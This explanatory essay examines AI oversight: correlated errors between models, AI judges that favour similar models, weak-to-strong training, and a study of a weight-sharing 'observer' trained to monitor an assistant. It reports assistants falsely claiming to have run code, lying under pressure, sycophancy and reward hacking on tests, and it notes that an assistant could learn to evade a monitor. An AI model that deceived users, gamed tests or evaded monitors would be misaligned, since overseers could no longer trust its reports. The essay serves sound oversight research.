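Geirhos and colleagues compared people with image-recognition networks. In their experiment, people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. Some of the pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. On these, the average k was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network.

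They also tested CORnet-S, a network whose designers had called it the best current model of the part of the primate brain that recognizes objects. Its errors resembled ResNet-50's (k = 0.711) much more than people's (k = 0.066), and they resembled people's no more than ResNet-50's did.

We should compare 0.068 with 0.331 rather than with 1, because even people don't match each other closely. Some human errors are probably lapses of attention, which two people would not share even if they recognized objects in the same way. Matching errors don't prove that two reasoners use the same method either. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two sorting programs can use different methods and always produce the same list.

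Differences in accuracy also exaggerate the gap between people and networks. On silhouettes, for example, people were right 75% of the time and the networks 54%, which limits k to about 0.56. Klein and colleagues reanalysed a later set of results covering 52 networks and found that people still resembled each other more than any network resembled people. But they could not reliably say which of two similarly ranked networks was more human-like. Even with 400 pictures, the margin of uncertainty around k is about 0.2 wide, and they recommend using at least 1,000 pictures.

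Language models learn from human writing, so we might expect their mistakes to be more like ours. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that changing a single word in an everyday reasoning problem can make both people and models answer wrongly. Both do well on a problem in which soup gets warmer, but badly on one in which soup on the table gets colder. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) compares errors on 56 tasks that both people and models sometimes got wrong. The models made broadly the same kinds of error as people, but showed weaker and less consistent order effects (changes in answers when the order of presentation changes).

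These results don't include a k to compare with the one for image networks. The same kinds of error can occur on different items. For example, two doctors may each miss one fracture in twenty, but if they miss fractures in different patients, each can catch the other's mistakes.

### Different wrong answers

Error consistency records only whether each answer is right. If two models get the same 40 of 100 multiple-choice questions wrong, their k is 1, even if they never choose the same wrong option. This matters to an overseer because when two models choose different wrong options, their disagreement at least shows that something needs checking.

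*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It keeps the formula for k but counts different wrong answers as disagreement. Suppose each of the 100 questions has four options, and the models pick the same wrong option on 20 of the 40 they both miss. Observed agreement is then 60% + 20% = 80%. By chance, both would be right on 36% of questions and both wrong on 16%. When both were wrong, they would pick the same one of the three wrong options a third of the time, so expected agreement is 36% + 5.3% = 41.3%. CAPA is (0.80 − 0.413) / (1 − 0.413), or 0.66.

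CAPA can also use the probability that a model gives to each option, and not only its top choice. Observed agreement on a question is then

p₁(A) × p₂(A) + p₁(B) × p₂(B) + …,

where p₁(A) is the first model's probability for option A, and so on. This is the chance that the models would match if each drew an answer at random according to its own probabilities. One model might split two options 49% to 51% and another 51% to 49%. Their top choices differ, although they hardly disagree, and the formula gives 0.50. If one model gives an option 99% and the other gives it 51%, their top choices match, but the second model is almost guessing. The formula gives 0.51, so the two cases come out nearly the same.

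### AI judges and the models they resemble

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test nine AI judges on answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard questions in 14 subjects. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The judges marked the other answers right or wrong without an answer key.

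All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. The correlation remained, at between 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the judge, after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, which they needed to do because accurate models might simply resemble accurate judges. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

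An AI judge that gets a question wrong will mark the same wrong answer correct when another model gives it, even if the judge has no bias toward models like itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) isolated this effect by using one model's answers as the answer key for marking the others.

Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and a weaker model on 60. Both are right on 55. Both are wrong on 15, and on 9 of those they give the same wrong answer. The judge accepts the 64 answers that match its own, so the weaker model scores 4 more than it should. Suppose a stronger model is right on 90 questions, including 77 that the judge also gets right, and shares 5 wrong answers with the judge. It scores 82, which is 8 fewer than it should, because the judge rejects its answers to the 13 questions that only the stronger model got right.

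Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. An overseer that uses its own answers to grade a stronger delegate will therefore penalize the delegate for the knowledge that makes it worth consulting. An overseer that examines the delegate's argument may do better, since it could come to accept an answer it would not have found itself.

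### How often models share a wrong answer

Kim and colleagues also measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong, using data from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Average rate of choosing the same wrong option | Rate expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

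Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each with models in its group from other developers, and similarly found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

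These figures probably overstate how much the models' reasoning has in common. The chance rates assume that all wrong options are equally attractive, but exam writers try to include tempting ones. Answer keys also contain mistakes, and when the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error. Such questions make up a larger share of a very accurate model's few recorded errors, which could explain part of the rise with accuracy.

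Even so, the overlap makes second opinions from AI models less valuable. If three independent judges are each right 90% of the time, their majority vote is wrong on 2.8% of yes-or-no questions. If all three draw on a common source for half of their answers, which makes k 0.5 for each pair, the majority is wrong 6.4% of the time. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot bring the error rate below 5%. Li and colleagues' jury of three models, which unanimously accepted a false claim about a security flaw, may have failed because of this kind of overlap.

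A simulation of hiring by Kim and colleagues shows the effect on a larger scale. Each firm used a language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms ranking applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interview anywhere. When the firms used models chosen at random from a pool of 20, about 20% of applicants got none. (Some of them may have been unsuitable for the job.)

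Both studies are from 2025, so their figures may not hold for 2026 models. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* found that the language models it tested made remarkably consistent errors, which suggests that the overlap has not disappeared, but it gives no rate comparable to the 60%. Repeating the measurement on the same exams might not show whether the figures still hold, because a model that answers 98% of 1,000 questions correctly makes only 20 errors to compare. Klein and colleagues suggest aiming for an accuracy of about 75%, so a new study would need harder questions.

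### Difference and accuracy

An overseer that makes different errors from the delegate is no use if it is usually wrong. Someone who answers by tossing a coin, for example, has a k of zero with every delegate. The delegate described earlier makes 100 errors in 1,000 yes-or-no answers. An overseer that is right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the delegate's, catches 80 of those errors but also disputes 180 right answers. An overseer that is right 95% of the time and has a k of 0.5 with the delegate catches only 60 errors but disputes just 10 right answers.

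The better choice depends on how much harm a missed error would do and how much work it takes to investigate an objection. In another of Kim and colleagues' simulations, accuracy mattered more than avoiding shared errors. Firms hired the best applicants when they used each AI company's latest model, although these models shared more errors than randomly selected models did.

Difference also helps when a weaker model trains a stronger one. In weak-to-strong training, a small model that has learned a task labels examples, and a larger model learns from those labels. Burns and colleagues found that the larger model can become more accurate than the smaller one. They attributed this to the labels drawing out abilities that the larger model already has.

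Goel and colleagues repeated this with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. The larger models initially averaged 75.1% accuracy and their supervisors 79.2%. After training on the supervisors' labels, the larger models reached 82.5%. They improved most on tasks where their errors had overlapped least with the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy.

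To find out where the improvement came from, Goel and colleagues also trained a version of each larger model on the correct answers, to estimate the best it could do. On questions that this version got right and the supervisor got wrong, the model trained on the supervisor's labels was right 71.9% of the time. It can't have learned those answers from the supervisor, so they support Burns and colleagues' explanation. On questions that the supervisor got right and the version trained on correct answers got wrong, the model trained on the supervisor's labels was right 42.2% of the time, so it seems to have learned something there that training on the correct answers had not taught it.

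Goel and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations. To show that the difference between supervisor and student causes the improvement, someone would have to make the supervisor less like the student without reducing the supervisor's accuracy, and nobody has a good method for that.

### An observer with the same weights

In the experiments so far, the overseer had to judge whether answers were true. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), the overseer instead had to report what the delegate had done. The researchers also made this overseer, called the observer, as similar to the delegate as possible. Both ran on the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) of the language model Qwen3.6-27B.

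A chat model's conversations have labelled roles, such as user and assistant. The researchers added an observer role, which answers questions about the assistant. In one conversation, the assistant falsely claimed to have run some code. It repeated the claim when the user asked about it, but the observer reported that the claim was false. The assistant never sees the questions to the observer or its replies.

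The researchers first trained the observer on about 45,000 examples of two kinds. In the first, it saw a user's request and had to predict something about the assistant's reply, such as its opening words. In the second, the assistant had secret instructions to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer had to answer questions about the reply without seeing the instructions. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the questions and answers after reading the assistant's replies.

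The researchers then trained the observer to reason before it answered. In one exercise, it predicted how often the assistant would behave in a certain way if someone edited the request. The reward was 1 − (p − y)², where p is the predicted rate and y is the rate the researchers measured by running the assistant on the edited request. The observer therefore earned the most reward by giving well-calibrated predictions. Throughout both stages, the researchers also trained the assistant to keep answering as it had before.

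None of the five tests used the kinds of question in the training data.

| Test | What the observer had to judge | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Would the assistant's view of a moral dilemma change if the user had not stated an opinion? | 1,500 |
| Lies under pressure | Did the assistant give an answer it didn't believe after the user mentioned a harmful purpose? | 146 |
| Reward hacking | Is the assistant about to cheat on a software test? | 40 |
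| False claims | Did the assistant lie, for example about having run code or being human? | 400 |
| Value leakage | Would the assistant's estimate of a quantity move if a donation depended on it? | 262 |

The researchers scored each method by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a yes-or-no judgement, this is the probability that a randomly chosen case of bad behaviour gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen innocent case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three guilty cases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three innocent ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The guilty case scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

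| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant with similar training, asked about itself | 0.877 |
| Assistant trained to be honest, asked about itself | 0.864 |
| GLM-5.3, a much larger model, reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Original assistant, asked about itself | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the observer's data | 0.647 |

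(A tool for turning the model's activity into words scored 0.796. For Inkling-Small, the detailed results give a best average of 0.663, not the 0.684 in the main text.)

Most of a monitor's alarms can be false even when its AUROC is high. For the test of lies, the researchers found 73 lies and 3,983 honest answers, then kept only 73 of the honest answers so that the two groups were equal. The observer's AUROC on this test was 0.814. A monitor at about that level might catch three-quarters of the lies and wrongly flag a quarter of the honest answers. On the full set, it would flag about 55 lies and 996 honest answers, so only about one alarm in 19 would be genuine.

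### What the comparison proves

The researchers attribute part of the observer's advantage to sharing weights with the assistant, because Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, which don't share those weights, learned from the same data and did much worse. But GLM-5.3 did better than both without any of this training. The gap was widest on false claims, where GLM-5.3 scored 0.995 and the two trained models scored only 0.52 to 0.63, not far above guessing.

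A reader can identify those false claims from the transcript alone. For example, if an assistant that can't run code says it has just run a test, the claim is false. So lack of access to the assistant's internals can't explain why the trained outsiders failed. Perhaps the training suited them badly, or they were poor judges to begin with. Either way, the gap between 0.907 and 0.684 overstates what shared weights contribute.

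The gap between the observer and GLM-5.3 is smaller, and these two differ in training and size as well as in weights. When the researchers let both reason before answering, they scored almost the same, with 0.823 for the observer and 0.822 for GLM-5.3. A fairer test of shared weights would be to train GLM-5.3 on the same data. Another would be to train Qwen3.6-27B to observe a different model and see whether it loses its advantage.

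Some of the tests are also small. The test for reward hacking has 20 guilty and 20 innocent cases, so an AUROC of 0.9 would have a margin of error of about 0.1 either way. Yet it counts as much towards the average as the test with 1,500 cases.

The pattern across the tests is better evidence for the researchers' explanation than the averages are. The observer had no advantage on false claims, where it scored 0.984. Its advantage was largest on sycophancy and value leakage, which depend on how the assistant would have answered a different request. That answer isn't in the transcript, but it depends on the assistant's weights, which the observer shares. On a separate test of predicting features of the assistant's replies, the observer was right 63% of the time, compared with 48% for GLM-5.3 and 43% for a trained outsider.

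An overseer that can run the assistant can test for sycophancy more directly. The researchers established the right answers for sycophancy this way, by asking the assistant each question 15 times without the user's opinion and 5 times with it. The observer's prediction takes less work, but the experiment is more reliable and worth the extra work when the stakes are high enough.

### Judging answers and judging conduct

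Goel and colleagues' results seem to favour an overseer unlike the delegate, while the observer did well because it was almost identical to the delegate. These results are compatible because the overseers were answering different questions. An overseer checking whether an answer is true will approve the delegate's mistakes if it shares the false beliefs behind them. Those shared beliefs are useful when the overseer is checking whether the delegate said what it believed, because they are evidence of what the delegate believes.

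For example, one question in the test of lies asks which solvent has a flash point above −4°C. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it differed from what the assistant reliably said when nobody mentioned a weapon, whether or not that usual answer was correct. If the assistant gave a wrong answer that it sincerely believed, a chemist would see the error but could not tell whether the assistant was lying or mistaken. An observer with the same false belief could recognize the answer as honest, but would not help correct the chemistry.

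An overseer that needs to know both things could ask an accurate model with a different pattern of errors whether the answer is true, and ask the observer whether the assistant meant it. The observer's report would still need checking, because training that gave the assistant bad aims might affect the observer too. Training the observer did affect the assistant, enough that every other method in the study became better, on average, at detecting the assistant's misbehaviour.

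That side effect was welcome, but the researchers warn that the assistant could also influence the observer. They advise developers not to reward or penalize the assistant based on the observer's reports, since this could teach it to evade the observer. They have not tested the observer on a model with a hidden objective, where an overseer would most need an honest account from inside the model.
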